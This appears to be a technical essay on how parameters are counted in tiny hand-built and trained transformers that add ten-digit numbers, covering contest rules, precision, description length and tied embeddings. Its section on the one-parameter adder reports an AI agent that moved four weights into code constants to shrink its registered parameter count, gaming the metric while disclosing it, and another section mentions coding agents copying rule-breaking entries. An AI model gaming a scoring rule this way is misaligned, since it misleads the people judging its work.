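# Parameter reduction and interpretability in small hand-designed transformer circuits

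## Where the parameters of a small transformer sit

A transformer is a kind of neural network that turns a sequence of symbols into a prediction. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and nearly all large language models now use it. Those models have billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Since February 2026, researchers and hobbyists have competed to build a transformer that adds two ten-digit numbers with as few parameters as possible, and the leading entries need only a few dozen or fewer. Some are constructed models, whose weights a designer or a compiler sets by reasoning, and others are trained models, whose weights a general learning algorithm finds from data. Both groups achieve much of their parameter reduction by using a single table to read tokens in and to score possible next tokens,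 and by fixing in advance which earlier positions the network takes information from.

Interest in such models comes largely from mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside a network. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. A circuit is the part of a network that carries out one identifiable computation. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes the ambitious version of the aim as reading a network the way one reads a program, with an account of each weight that holds in every context. This is difficult in ordinary language models because of superposition. They store more features than they have dimensions, so features overlap in the same numbers, and a large weight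 between two features may serve no purpose. If a model has only a few dozen parameters, a person can at least look at all of them, though that doesn't guarantee understanding the computation.

### From a token to a prediction

A transformer works on tokens, the items of a fixed vocabulary. Twelve are enough for addition: ten digits, a plus sign and an equals sign. *About the Addition Competition*, the rules of a contest run by the investment firm Paradigm, gives a typical layout, in which the model receives 0001234567+0009876543= and must produce the sum one digit at a time. At each step, the model scores every token in the vocabulary. The model is autoregressive, meaning that a loop outside it appends the highest-scoring token to the sequence and runs the model again on the longer sequence.

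The embedding is a table with one row of numbers for each token, and the length of a row is the width of the model. In *Fully Interpretable Minimal Transformers*, Mahajne and Moldwin (2026) trained a one-layer model of width 2, so every vector inside it could be plotted as a point on a plane. Their sequences mixed the numbers 0 to 10 with plus signs, and the token after each plus sign had to be the most recent even number, so 5 3 8 7 + is followed by 8. After training, the six even numbers were well separated from one another in the embedding. The five odd numbers were close together, which makes sense because the task doesn't require telling 3 from 7. The plus sign was far from both groups.

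A token has the same embedding row wherever it occurs, and the network needs some way to represent order. Small models use four kinds of position encoding:

- A learned encoding is a second table, with one row per position, which the model adds to the token's row.
- A sinusoidal encoding fills that table from sine and cosine waves of different frequencies, so there is nothing to learn. Vaswani and colleagues tried both and got nearly identical results.
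- A rotary encoding rotates the vectors that attention compares, by an angle proportional to position. The comparison then depends only on the distance between two positions, as *Higher-Dimensional Rotary Position Embedding* (2026) sets out, and the model stores no position vector, a point that *Translution* (2025) stresses.
- ALiBi, short for attention with linear biases, subtracts a penalty from each attention score in proportion to distance.

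The residual stream is a vector at each position. It starts as the token's embedding row, plus the position's embedding row if there is one, and every later component adds its output to it. Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as a communication channel. It does no processing itself, and components pass information to one another only by adding to it and reading from it.

Attention moves information between positions. Each attention head has four matrices, and large models run many heads in parallel. Three of the matrices compute a query W_Q x, a key W_K x and a value W_V x from the vector x at each position. To update position i, the head takes the dot product of the query at i with the key at each position up to and including i, and divides each result by the square root of the head size, which is the length of the query and key vectors. A causal mask excludes later positions. A softmax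 then turns the scaled dot products into positive weights that sum to one, called the attention pattern. The head adds up the values in proportion to these weights, multiplies the sum by the output matrix W_O, and adds the result to the residual stream at i.

In the last-even-number model, Mahajne and Moldwin found the queries of the plus sign close to the keys of even numbers and well away from the keys of odd ones. The position table had arranged itself like a ladder, which lets the latest even number outscore earlier ones. The value then supplies the identity of that number. (Their model drops W_O, which it can afford to do because head size and width are both 2.)

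The MLP, or multilayer perceptron, follows attention and acts on each position separately. One matrix expands the vector into more hidden units, a nonlinear function such as ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and a second matrix shrinks the result back to the model's width. An adder needs this nonlinearity to represent the jump when a column's sum reaches ten. Mahajne and Moldwin's MLP has 32 hidden units and 128 weights, not counting biases, compared with 12 weights in their three attention matrices.

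Most transformers also normalise the residual vector before a component uses it, by subtracting the average, dividing by the spread, and then applying a learned scale and shift. Elhage and colleagues point out that every step except the division can be folded into the neighbouring matrices. Many of the smallest adders use a version of normalisation with no parameters. The final component is the unembedding, a table with one vector per token. The dot product of a token's vector with the final residual vector is that token's score.

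### Where a head reads, and what it moves

The usual description of attention runs two jobs together, and Elhage and colleagues pulled them apart. The query and key matrices only ever act through the product W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K, and the sole effect of that product is on the attention pattern. The value and output matrices only ever act through W_OV = W_O W_V. If A_ij is the weight that position i gives to position j, the head adds to the residual stream at i the vector

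Σ_j A_ij W_OV x_j

The pattern A mixes positions without transforming the contents of each vector, and W_OV transforms those contents the same way at every position. Elhage and colleagues call the two paths the QK circuit and the OV circuit.

Elhage and colleagues also describe a thought experiment in which one runs the model once, records every attention pattern, and then runs it again using the recorded patterns instead of computing new ones. The query and key matrices play no part in the second run. In a transformer without MLPs, and ignoring normalisation, the scores for the next token then become a linear function of the input tokens. This is a large simplification, but it leaves out the MLP, which an adder depends on for the arithmetic. Elhage and colleagues admitted that they had made much less progress with MLPs than with attention.

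This split also limits what one head can express. A head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because one factor determines where the head reads and a separate factor determines how what it reads changes the prediction. Elhage and colleagues often saw such errors in their trained one-layer models. The restriction matters little for addition, because which two digits belong together depends only on their columns. The frozen patterns of the thought experiment still differ between inputs, since the model computed them from tokens. In an adder, the designer can write down a single pattern that works for every input. This fixed routing makes the query and key matrices unnecessary.

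### Counting one model

Take a model with a vocabulary of 12, a width of 4 and a learned table of 34 positions, which is room for two ten-digit numbers, two signs and an eleven-digit sum with one place to spare. Give it one head of size 4 and an MLP with 8 hidden units. Leave out normalisation and biases (constants that a layer adds after multiplying by a matrix). The count follows from the shapes:

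| Component | Shape | Parameters | After three reductions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 12 × 4 | 48 | 48 |
| Learned positions | 34 × 4 | 136 | 0 |
| Query and key matrices | two of 4 × 4 | 32 | 0 |
| Value and output matrices | two of 4 × 4 | 32 | 32 |
| MLP | 4 × 8 and 8 × 4 | 64 | 64 |
| Unembedding | 4 × 12 | 48 | 0 |
| Total | | 360 | 144 |

Nearly two thirds of the 360 parameters are in lookup tables. The position table alone has 136, more than attention and the MLP combined (128). This is peculiar to narrow models, because tables grow in proportion to the width, whereas the matrices grow with its square if the MLP widens in step. In the base model of Vaswani and colleagues, with width 512 and 2,048 hidden units, a single MLP has about 2.1 million weights, while a table of 34 positions would need about 17,000. Savings in such tables that would be negligible in a large model can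 therefore make up most of the possible reduction in a small one.

The right-hand column applies three reductions in turn. Reusing the embedding table as the unembedding (tied embeddings, as in the original transformer) removes 48 parameters and leaves 312. Replacing the learned positions with a fixed formula removes 136 and leaves 176. Setting the attention pattern in advance removes the 32 parameters in W_Q and W_K and leaves 144.

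Each reduction in parameters constrains the model. A tied embedding table has to both represent the input digit and serve as the target for the output digit, and a fixed attention pattern cannot respond to the tokens. Not everyone agrees that numbers chosen in advance should be left out of the parameter count.

### The addition task

Ten-digit addition suits this kind of work because the rule is short and the 10²⁰ ordered pairs are far too many to memorise. The school method goes column by column from the right. If a column holds the digits a and b, and the incoming carry is c (0 or 1), the answer digit is the remainder when a + b + c is divided by 10. The outgoing carry is 1 if a + b + c is at least 10, and 0 otherwise. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) analyses addition the same way, with each answer digit depending on its own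 pair of digits and the carry from the previous position.

Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a machine-learning researcher who maintains the public contest AdderBoard, divides addition into three parts and matches each to a piece of the transformer. Attention aligns the two digits that share a column, and the MLP adds the column. Autoregressive generation passes the carry along, since every digit the model writes becomes part of its next input.

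Carries are awkward for a model that writes the highest digit first, because the last column can change the first digit of the answer. For example, the sum of 4999999999 and 5000000000 begins with 9, but the sum of 4999999999 and 5000000001 begins with 1. If the model writes the lowest digit first, it can work out each carry from the previous column's pair of digits and the digit it just wrote there. A pair that sums to ten or more always produces a carry, and one that sums to eight or less never does. If the pair sums to nine, there is a carry if the model wrote 0 and no carry if it wrote 9.

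### AdderBoard

The contest grew out of an experiment in which Papailiopoulos used the same prompt to ask two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to train the smallest possible transformer that does ten-digit addition with at least 99% accuracy. Claude Code produced a two-layer model of width 16 with 6,080 parameters. Codex needed only 1,644 parameters because it treated pairs of digits as single tokens, and its model reached 99.04% accuracy. Other people quickly suspected that both parameter counts were far higher than necessary. Litzenberger, in *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition*, guessed before building anything that 100 parameters would be enough.

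Every entry is tested on the same 10 edge cases (boundary values and the longest carry chains) and 10,000 random pairs generated from a fixed seed. To qualify, it must get the whole sum right in at least 99% of cases. Paradigm uses the same numbers in its own contest.

A model can pass the 99% threshold without being able to add, because carries that travel a long way are rare. Two random digits have a 45% chance of summing to ten or more, which produces a carry, but only a 10% chance of summing to exactly nine, which passes along a carry from the right. Suppose a model works out each answer digit from its own column and the two columns to the right. It fails when both of those columns sum to nine and a carry arrives from further away. Liu's February 2026 post, *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition*, put the accuracy of such a scheme at 99.5%, which would qualify. That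 is about right for a single digit, but the model would get roughly 3.6% of whole answers wrong on random pairs and so would not qualify. With one more column, it would fail on only about 0.3% of pairs and qualify comfortably, even if it got all ten edge cases wrong. Most of the leading entries score 100%, which is much better evidence that they can add, but 10,000 random pairs should include only about three in which a carry crosses four or more columns that sum to nine.

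Other rules keep the arithmetic inside the network. The model must contain at least one self-attention layer. This rule matters because, according to Liu, a recurrent network, which passes its own state from step to step, could probably add with fewer than ten parameters, using one unit for the current digit and another for the carry. The code around the model must be ordinary next-token generation, with no explicit carry variable and no logic that pairs up digits. Papailiopoulos suggests checking whether the same inference code would run a different task if someone swapped in different weights. Entrants may choose the input format, including reversed digits, as long as it is fixed and does not encode the answer. In the parameter count, shared values count once, learned position encodings count in full, and fixed ones are left out.

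AdderBoard ranks trained and hand-coded entries separately. A trained entry may use any learning algorithm that is generic and would work on other models and other data. A hand-coded entry has weights that someone worked out analytically. In the terms Papailiopoulos uses for a harder task in *Can You Train a Computer?*, it is a proof of existence, showing that suitable weights exist but not whether training would find them. A trained entry also shows that training can find them, at least for one architecture and one training recipe.

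Trained and constructed adders differ widely in parameter count. Zarechnev (2026), in *57 Parameters Is All You Need*, trained an adder with 57 parameters. Ganesan (2026), in *Infinity Machine*, reports a constructed adder with 5 parameters that solved all 10,010 problems, and gives the previous record as 6 or 10, depending on how strictly one counts.

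## What counts as a parameter

Zarechnev's total of 57 parameters and Ganesan's total of 5 each depend on a decision about which numbers to count, so they may not be directly comparable. A transformer contains many untrained numbers that affect its output. Omitting them hardly changes the total for a model with billions of weights, but counting one more constant in a five-parameter adder raises the total by a fifth.

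### Weights, constants and choices

Learned weights clearly count as parameters, since training starts them at random values and then adjusts them. A tied weight is a weight that the model uses in more than one place. *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026) itemises the parameters of the 57-parameter adder. The most heavily used item is a 2 × 5 matrix that produces the values that attention moves, acts as the second layer of the MLP, and converts the final vector into token scores. Its 10 numbers count once, so the model has 57 parameters instead of the 77 it would have with three separate matrices.

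A model uses a frozen constant as it would a weight, but training never changes it. Zarechnev places the digit positions on a spiral defined by four fixed numbers, including a radius of 3.5 and a rise of 0.15 per position. An earlier version of the adder learned all four, arriving at a radius of 3.56 and a rise of 0.17. Freezing them lowered the parameter count by 4, although the model still depends on a spiral of much the same shape. Another six frozen numbers, all zero, give the positions of the plus sign and the end token.

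Structural zeros and identity matrices take up entries in a matrix but do little. A zero means that two parts of the network aren't connected, and an identity matrix copies a vector unchanged. A designer could usually remove either by writing the code differently.

Hyperparameters are choices made before training, such as the width, the number of heads or the period of a position encoding. Constants in the code are numbers that appear in the program's arithmetic instead of in its list of weights, such as a factor of 60 that multiplies every attention score. Training can't change these constants, and standard parameter-counting tools omit them. NeuroBench's *Parameter Count*, part of a benchmark suite for neural networks, defines the count as whatever the parameters() method returns in PyTorch, the software people use to write most of these models. That method lists only numbers that the programmer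 has registered as parameters.

The two addition contests count parameters differently. Papailiopoulos's contest exempts fixed position encodings. Paradigm's counts every parameter tensor, trained or frozen, and nearly all other stored tables (called buffers in PyTorch). It counts tied weights separately unless they share a memory address.

| Kind of number | AdderBoard | Paradigm |
|---|---|---|
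| Learned weight | Counts | Counts |
| Tied weight | Counts once | Counts once if the copies share memory |
| Fixed position encoding | Free | Counts if the model stores it |
| Other frozen constant | No explicit rule | Counts if the model stores it |
| Structural zero or identity | No explicit rule; entrants often leave it out | Counts if the model stores it |
| Hyperparameter | Free in practice | Free |
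| Constant in the code | No explicit rule | Escapes the count |

The parameter count under Paradigm's rule, which sounds stricter, depends on how someone writes the program. If Zarechnev's code stored the ten frozen numbers as parameters, the adder would have 67. If it stored the finished spiral as a table of ten positions with three coordinates each, plus the six zeros, the adder would have 93. If it computed everything from constants in the code, the count would again be 57. The network would give the same answers in all three cases.

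AdderBoard's exemption for fixed positions has a different weakness, which is that it lets designers build the layout of the problem into the model without raising the parameter count. Papailiopoulos took the exemption from the original transformer paper, where the sinusoids cover a wide range of wavelengths that aren't specific to any task. Several entries on the board use a single sinusoid with a period of 11. If each number consists of ten digits and a separator, digits in the same column are 11 positions apart, so this period gives them identical position vectors.

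### One adder under several rules

The parameter count of Litzenberger's hand-built adder can vary widely with the counting rule. *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition* gives a series of counts for it, and *TinyAdder*, Litzenberger's published code, includes versions with 95, 36 and 9 parameters. The figures of 28, 22 and 12 are estimates of what further changes would achieve.

| Parameters | How Litzenberger gets there | What changes |
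|---|---|---|
| 95 | Count every non-zero weight in the full matrices | Starting point |
| 36 | Count identity matrices as nothing, and a value copied to several outputs as one | Rule |
| 28 | Reuse the digit column of the embedding, scaled and shifted, for the candidate answers | Design |
| About 22 | Use rotary encoding in some heads, in place of keys that select positions, and ALiBi in others | Design |
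| About 12 | Leave out the embedding | Rule |
| 9 | Count shared values once, and generate evenly spaced numbers with a command | Mostly rule |

The parameter count fell from 95 to about 12. Changes to the counting rules removed 69 parameters, while redesigning the network removed only about 14. The largest single step, from 95 to 36, requires no change to what the network computes. Litzenberger acknowledges in the post that the definition of a parameter is a matter of opinion, and admits to pushing the rules in the notes at the top of the 9-parameter code.

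The 9-parameter version relies on arange, a standard command that returns evenly spaced numbers, such as the digits 0 to 9. Writing those digits out by hand would take ten values. Litzenberger remarks that if arange doesn't add to the count and only unique values do, the total can become almost arbitrarily small. The count also leaves out the ALiBi slope, though according to the post it should arguably be included. The slope is the natural logarithm of 10, which makes attention weights fall tenfold with each step back along the sequence, and this is how base ten enters the model.

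Other people also objected to the count of 36. In the Hacker News discussion *Smallest transformer that can add two 10-digit numbers*, ks2048 (2026) pointed out that the code contains a 14 × 5 embedding table and argued that when a person sets the weights by hand, "One could say all those are parameters!" Litzenberger replied that most of the 70 cells are zero and that a sparse matrix with 14 parameters would be equivalent.

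This reply is right about what the model computes, but a description of a sparse matrix must also specify which 14 cells hold the values. There are about 2⁴⁷ ways to choose 14 cells out of 70, so specifying the choice takes about 47 bits, less than one 64-bit number. That would be trivial in most models, but it is not obviously negligible in a model with nine numbers. Litzenberger's case for ignoring zeros is strongest when the pattern of zeros is regular, as in an identity matrix, because a few words are then enough to describe it.

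### The one-parameter adder

In October 2026 an AI agent exploited the gap between weights and code. The agent belonged to Infinity Machine, Ganesan's system in which AI agents propose solutions and a separate program scores them. In an earlier session, an agent had designed an adder with five weights:

- an angle of 2π/10, which spaces out the ten digits
- a factor of 60, which sharpens attention
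- a factor of 30, which sharpens the decision about whether to carry
- a carry threshold of 1.5 times the angle
- a gain of 2, which scales the output of one attention head

In the next session, the agent "reached one parameter", as Ganesan puts it, in two and a half minutes. It had moved the values 60, 30, 1.5 and 2 from the weights into the Python function that computes the model's output, leaving the angle as the only registered parameter. A comment in the code labelled one of the former weights "not a weight".

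The new model used the same arithmetic as the old one and still added correctly. It would have 1 parameter under NeuroBench's definition. Ganesan's strict counter includes constants that act as weights wherever they appear, which brought the total back to 5. The agent disclosed the four constants in its final message, listing them under "Review risk" and warning that a reviewer might see them as weights hidden in the architecture.

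Existing safeguards targeted different tricks. AdderBoard's ban on addition-specific code doesn't obviously cover multiplying by 60. Ganesan tested the five-parameter adder by replacing its weights with random values, which reduced its accuracy to zero. This result rules out a program that ignores its weights and adds the numbers in Python. The same test wouldn't expose the one-parameter version, because randomizing the angle alone would also ruin its answers.

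Strict counting still requires judgement about what acts as a weight. Ganesan's total of 5 leaves out the period of 11 in the position encoding and the offset that points one head at the current column and the other at the previous one. Both could reasonably count as part of the architecture, but changing either would make the adder fail.

The same kind of disagreement probably explains the two figures that Ganesan gives for the previous record, 6 (disputed) and 10 (strict). Ganesan doesn't explain the dispute. Unlike AdderBoard's rule, the strict counter includes constants that act as weights, so the figure of 6 most likely omits some of these. The figure of 10 matches an adder by a contestant called lokimorty, which once led AdderBoard's hand-coded ranking. Ganesan's adder halved the record if the previous figure was 10, and beat it by one parameter if it was 6.

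### A single number can hold a whole dataset

Even if everyone agreed on which numbers to count, a parameter count would ignore how much information each number holds. A single real number of unlimited precision can encode any finite dataset.

A single number can store every answer to single-digit addition. There are 100 ordered pairs of digits, so writing each sum with two digits gives a 200-digit string that begins 00, 01, 02. Putting a decimal point in front of the string makes it a single number, α. To add a and b, a program skips the first 2 × (10a + b) digits after the decimal point and reads the next two. For 7 + 5, it skips 150 digits and reads 12.

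This model has one parameter and is always right. The same method works for ten-digit addition. There are 10²⁰ input pairs, and storing each sum takes eleven digits, so α has 1.1 × 10²¹ digits. By parameter count, this model would be smaller than every adder in either contest, even though it is just a table of answers.

Someone might try to ban such models by forbidding programs that pick out digits, but a smooth formula can do the same job:

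f(k) = sin²(2^(kr) · arcsin √α)

With a suitable α, this formula returns the kth item in a list of values between 0 and 1, each accurate to about r bits. It works because doubling an angle, measured as a fraction of a half-turn, shifts the fraction's binary digits one place to the left. Adding whole half-turns doesn't change sin², so digits that move past the binary point drop out. Multiplying the angle by 2^(kr) therefore discards the first k blocks of r bits and brings the next block to the front. By choosing α, one can make the formula reproduce any set of points on a graph, recording or picture as closely as one likes.

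This is possible because α has unlimited precision, which no computer provides. A standard 64-bit floating-point number has 53 significant bits, or about 16 decimal digits, so it could hold only eight of the hundred single-digit sums. The parameters of a real model can store at most their number multiplied by the bits in each, so a parameter count doesn't set any limit unless the precision is also given.

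Some of the adders on AdderBoard differ in numerical precision. Litzenberger's adder holds the entire sum in one activation (a number the network computes along the way), which takes at least 11 decimal digits. A 32-bit number has only about 7, so the model uses 64-bit arithmetic. Litzenberger said in the Hacker News discussion that the 36-parameter version would be impossible without it. A constructed entry with 33 parameters also uses 64-bit numbers.

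A model with fewer parameters can take more bits to store. Litzenberger's 36 parameters occupy 2,304 bits at 64 bits each, while Zarechnev's 57 would occupy 1,824 at 32 bits each, PyTorch's default. This comparison is unfair to Litzenberger, because the extra precision is for the running sum and many of the weights are simple values such as 1, −1 and −30. Comparing adders therefore requires both the precision of the stored weights and the precision of the arithmetic, which can differ.

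### Counting bytes

OpenAI's Parameter Golf contest limited the size of entries in bytes rather than parameters. Entrants trained a language model to predict held-out web text as well as possible. According to OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us*, the weights and training code together had to fit within 16 MB, and training could take no more than ten minutes on eight H100 chips. More than 1,000 people submitted over 2,000 entries in eight weeks.

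*What exactly counts toward the 16MB artifact size?*, a page of the contest's documentation, defines the limit as 16,000,000 bytes. The code counts at its full length, and the weights count after they are converted to 8-bit integers and compressed with zlib. Any outside data the model needs during the test also counts toward the limit.

Measuring bytes settles most of the arguments about adders without a separate ruling on each. A tied matrix is stored only once, and long runs of zeros compress to very little. Moving a weight into the code saves almost nothing, because the code must then contain the number. An α with 200 digits takes up as much space as any other 200 digits. Several strong entries also relied on better quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits and so helps meet the byte limit without changing the parameter count.

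Entrants still found new ways to test the limits of the rules. One submission let the model keep learning during the test, using only text on which it had already been scored. OpenAI accepted this after careful review. Changes to the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, also needed close checking, because miscounting bytes per token could unfairly improve a score. When entries that broke the rules scored unusually well, other contestants' coding agents sometimes copied the invalid idea and developed it further. Hundreds of submissions arrived on some days, so OpenAI built a bot to flag suspicious ones for human reviewers.

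A byte limit of this kind would work badly for ten-digit adders. Five 64-bit weights take up 40 bytes, but the Python program around them probably takes up thousands, so contestants would spend their time shortening variable names instead of removing weights.

Description length keeps the advantages of counting bytes and avoids this problem. It is the length of the shortest message from which someone with an agreed set of tools could rebuild the model. For adders, the tools might be a standard transformer program. The message would then specify only what that program does not fix, such as the input format, which weights are zero or tied, the period of the position encoding, and each weight to the precision it needs.

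*ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025) uses description length as an objective for a set of coloured-grid puzzles. Its system, CompressARC, looks for a short, self-contained program that prints all the puzzles with their solutions filled in. Searching all programs for the shortest would take far too long, so CompressARC searches a restricted family that is easier to explore. The same difficulty applies to adders, so any reported description length is an upper bound on the shortest possible one.

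The length of a description also depends on the agreed tools. If they included a command for adding two numbers, the description of an adder would be nearly empty. For a large model, the choice of tools affects the length much less than the weights do, but for an adder with only five weights, it could easily matter more.

Even so, description length shows a difference that parameter counts miss. Ganesan's five values are 2π/10, 60, 30, 2 and 1.5 times the first, which fit on one line. Zarechnev's normalisation weights, after rounding, are 3.64, 3.38, 3.18, 3.57 and 14.92, and no short formula generates them. The two adders therefore probably differ by more in bits than the ratio of 57 to 5 suggests. How much more depends on how coarsely one could round the learned weights before the adder gave wrong sums.

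### Four figures for a fair comparison

A fair comparison should start with the dense count, which is the number of cells in every matrix and table the model uses, including zeros, identities and frozen constants. It reflects the size of the network that runs, and no choice of counting rule can reduce it. Litzenberger's count of 95 is not quite a dense count because it omits the zeros, and the embedding table alone has 70 cells.

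The unique count comes next, along with its counting rule, which should state how it treats ties, frozen values and constants in the code, since the totals of 95, 36 and 9 differ on these points. The rule should also list the hyperparameters chosen to suit the task, such as a period of 11 or a slope of log 10, even if they don't count.

Precision needs separate entries for the stored weights and the arithmetic. The description length should come with the encoding and shared tools it assumes, but a rough upper bound is enough. For example, the five weights in Ganesan's adder take at most 320 bits at 64 bits each, and hard-coding four of them does not change this figure.

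## Using one embedding table for input and output

Tying sets the unembedding equal to the transpose of the embedding, W_U = W_Eᵀ. The model then uses the same row of numbers to represent a 7 in the input and to score 7 as a possible next token. This saves as many parameters as the vocabulary size times the width, which is 48 in the 360-parameter model counted earlier. Tying only works if the final vector has as many entries as an embedding row. *Beyond Weight Tying* (2018) treats this as a practical limitation for translation models, where the best sizes may differ. A transformer already meets this requirement because its residual stream has the same width throughout.

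Two groups recommended tying in 2016 and presented it at conferences in 2017. Both worked with LSTMs, a type of recurrent network then common in language modelling. In *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models*, Press and Wolf (2016) tied the tables of a model trained on Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text. This reduced the model from 66 to 51 million parameters and its perplexity on test text from 78.4 to 74.3. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better.) Perplexity on the training text rose from 37.8 to 48.5, which suggests that the smaller model did better on the test text because it overfitted less. Tying three tables in an English–French translation model cut it from 168 to 80 million parameters without hurting quality.

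Inan, Khosravi and Socher (2016), in *Tying Word Vectors and Word Classifiers*, gave a theoretical reason to expect one table to be enough. They added a term to the training loss that gives partial credit for words whose embeddings resemble the correct word's. They showed that, in an idealised case, the best output table is the transposed embedding table multiplied by some square matrix A. The network can apply A before the output step, so a separate output table adds nothing. To check this, they trained a small model with separate tables and measured the distance between the subspaces the two tables span, on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance was almost 1 with the ordinary loss and about 0.06 with the added term alone.

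Their argument assumes that the network has somewhere to put A. A very small model may not.

### With no layer in between

If a model passes the current token's embedding straight to an unembedding that uses the same table, the score of token B after token A is the dot product of their vectors, e_A · e_B. The dot product is the same in either order, so the model must give "York" after "New" the same score as "New" after "York". The probabilities can still differ, because the softmax divides each exponentiated score by a sum that depends on the current token.

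Repetition causes a worse problem. The squared distance between two vectors cannot be negative:

‖e_A − e_B‖² = e_A · e_A + e_B · e_B − 2 e_A · e_B ≥ 0

To write ABAB, B must score higher than A after A, so e_A · e_B > e_A · e_A, and A must score higher than B after B, so e_A · e_B > e_B · e_B. Adding these gives 2 e_A · e_B > e_A · e_A + e_B · e_B, which is impossible because it would make the squared distance between e_A and e_B negative. The model therefore cannot learn ABAB, however wide it is. Adding a constant to each token's score doesn't help, because the constants cancel in the sum.

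It can get one of the two steps right. If A's embedding is the number 1 and B's is 2, B outscores A by 2 to 1 after an A, but also by 4 to 2 after a B, so the output is ABBBB. More generally, when the token with the longest vector has just occurred, no other token can outscore it.

*word2vec Explained* (Goldberg and Levy, 2014) gives an early form of this argument in a footnote. Word2vec learns word vectors by predicting which words occur near each other, with no layer between its two tables. Words rarely occur next to themselves, so the model should give "dog" a low probability near "dog". If both tables held the same vector v for the word, v · v would have to be low, "which is impossible". That is slightly too strong, since a short vector has a small v · v, but two words that predict each other can't both have short vectors, because their dot product must be high.

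Press and Wolf found that tying damages word2vec. They compared the distances between word vectors with human ratings of how related the words are. After tying, the correlation fell from 0.66 to 0.50 on one benchmark and from 0.41 to 0.12 on another. Tying did not cause this damage in their LSTM models, where the layers between input and output separate the two roles of a vector.

A single weight is enough to make ABAB possible. Let A be +1 and B be −1, in a model of width 1. With nothing in between, A scores 1 and B scores −1 after A, so the model writes AAAA. Now put a weight of −1 between the tables:

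| Current token | Its vector | After the weight | Score of A | Score of B | Next token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | B |
| B | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | A |

In a transformer, the original vector stays in the residual stream, so a layer has to add −2x to turn x into −x. *Context Vectors are Reflections of Word Vectors in Half the Dimensions* (2019) applies a more general form of this negation to word2vec, computing each word's context vector by flipping the sign of half the entries in its word vector. Tying the vectors this way halved the number of parameters and produced word vectors of comparable quality.

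Flipping signs allows alternation but leaves the scores symmetric, and symmetric scores can't produce a cycle of three tokens. If AB is the score between A and B in either order, then producing ABCABC requires AB > AC after A, BC > AB after B, and AC > BC after C. Together these give BC > AB > AC > BC, which is impossible. A model of width 2 can produce the cycle if the three vectors are 120° apart and the layer between input and output rotates by 120°, because the rotation makes the score for B after A differ from the score for A after B.

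### When training gets stuck

Even if a layer can repair the symmetry, training may fail to find the right weights. Makkuva, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024), in *Attention with Markov*, studied this using random binary sequences in which each symbol depends only on the previous one. A 0 changes to a 1 with probability p, and a 1 changes to a 0 with probability q. They proved that a one-layer transformer with tied weights can represent the correct probabilities for every p and q, but that when p + q is greater than 1, there is a bad local minimum, where no small change to the weights reduces the loss even though much better weights exist.

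With p = 0.5 and q = 0.8, the correct probability that the next symbol is 1 is 0.5 after a 0 and 0.2 after a 1. The trained tied model instead predicted about 0.38 everywhere, which is the overall frequency of ones. Its shared vector had shrunk to a length of about 0.01, so the input barely affected the output. Without tying, the same parameter values are a saddle point, from which the loss can still decrease, and training reached the correct answer. Tied models with two or more layers stalled at the same loss for a while before improving.

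When p + q > 1, a symbol is less likely to follow itself than its overall frequency suggests. As long as the layers between input and output do little, a tied table can only make repetition more likely, so shrinking the table to zero is probably the best option. Most of the small trained adders have a single layer, but their next digit depends very little on the digit just written, so this problem may not affect them much.

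### Digits on an arc

Tying reduces two tables to one, and a parametric embedding reduces that table to a formula. Zarechnev's adder represents each digit with two numbers, which would normally take 20 parameters. It uses three instead, a radius A, a starting angle φ and a step δ:

e_d = (A cos(φ + dδ), A sin(φ + dδ))

The formula covers the whole vocabulary because the delimiters share a token with the digit 0 and differ from it only in position. The trained radius is 11.07 and the trained step is about 7.7°, which spreads the ten digits along an arc of 69.3°. An earlier version had separate horizontal and vertical radii. Their ratio after training was 1.005, so Zarechnev merged them, removing one parameter.

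The arc works as an output table because all ten vectors have the same length, so the digit whose vector is closest in direction to the final vector gets the highest score. With no layer between embedding and output, the model would copy the current digit.

When the arc is the input table and attention averages the embeddings of two digits, e_a and e_b, the result points at the angle φ + (a + b)δ/2, which depends only on the sum. For example, 3 and 9 average to a vector in the same direction as 6 and 6. The length varies with the difference between the digits, but on this arc it never falls by more than about 18%. *67 Parameters. Perfect Addition*, an interactive page about an earlier version of the adder, explains the same effect through height. The y-coordinate rises with the digit, so the average height encodes the sum. Height is less exact than the angle because it also depends on the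 vector's length.

Training may have placed the digits on less than a fifth of a circle because a full circle would make some sums ambiguous. A full circle would put 36° between neighbouring digits and make the output easier to read, but 2 and 7 would be opposite each other, as would 3 and 8, and both pairs would average to zero. The first pair sums to 9 and the second to 11, so the model couldn't compute the carry from the average.

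The arc also works in other architectures. The smallest trained entry in Papailiopoulos's AdderBoard ranking has 62 parameters and combines a three-parameter arc with a tied output table.

### Digits on a parabola

Designers who set weights by hand often use a parabola. Eight of the constructed entries that Papailiopoulos lists mention a parabolic or quadratic table, and at least three of them tie it. In its simplest form, digit d has the vector (d, d²). If the answer should be s, the network produces the final vector (2s, −1), and the score of digit d is

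2sd − d² = s² − (s − d)²

The right-hand side shows why this works. The term s² is the same for every digit, so the highest score goes to the digit closest to s. For s = 7:

| Digit | 2sd − d² | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 70 − 25 | 45 |
| 6 | 84 − 36 | 48 |
| 7 | 98 − 49 | 49 |
| 8 | 112 − 64 | 48 |
| 9 | 126 − 81 | 45 |

The read-out also rounds s to the nearest digit. At s = 7.3, digit 7 scores 53.2 and digit 8 scores 52.8, so the output is still 7, and it changes to 8 only once s passes 7.5. A designer therefore needs to get the sum into one coordinate with an error of less than a half, and doesn't have to compute any squares while the model runs.

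A margin of 1 is enough for a model that always picks the highest score. It would be less suitable for training, where the loss depends on probabilities, because the softmax of these scores gives 7 a probability of only about 56%. Multiplying the final vector by 10 would raise this to more than 99.9%.

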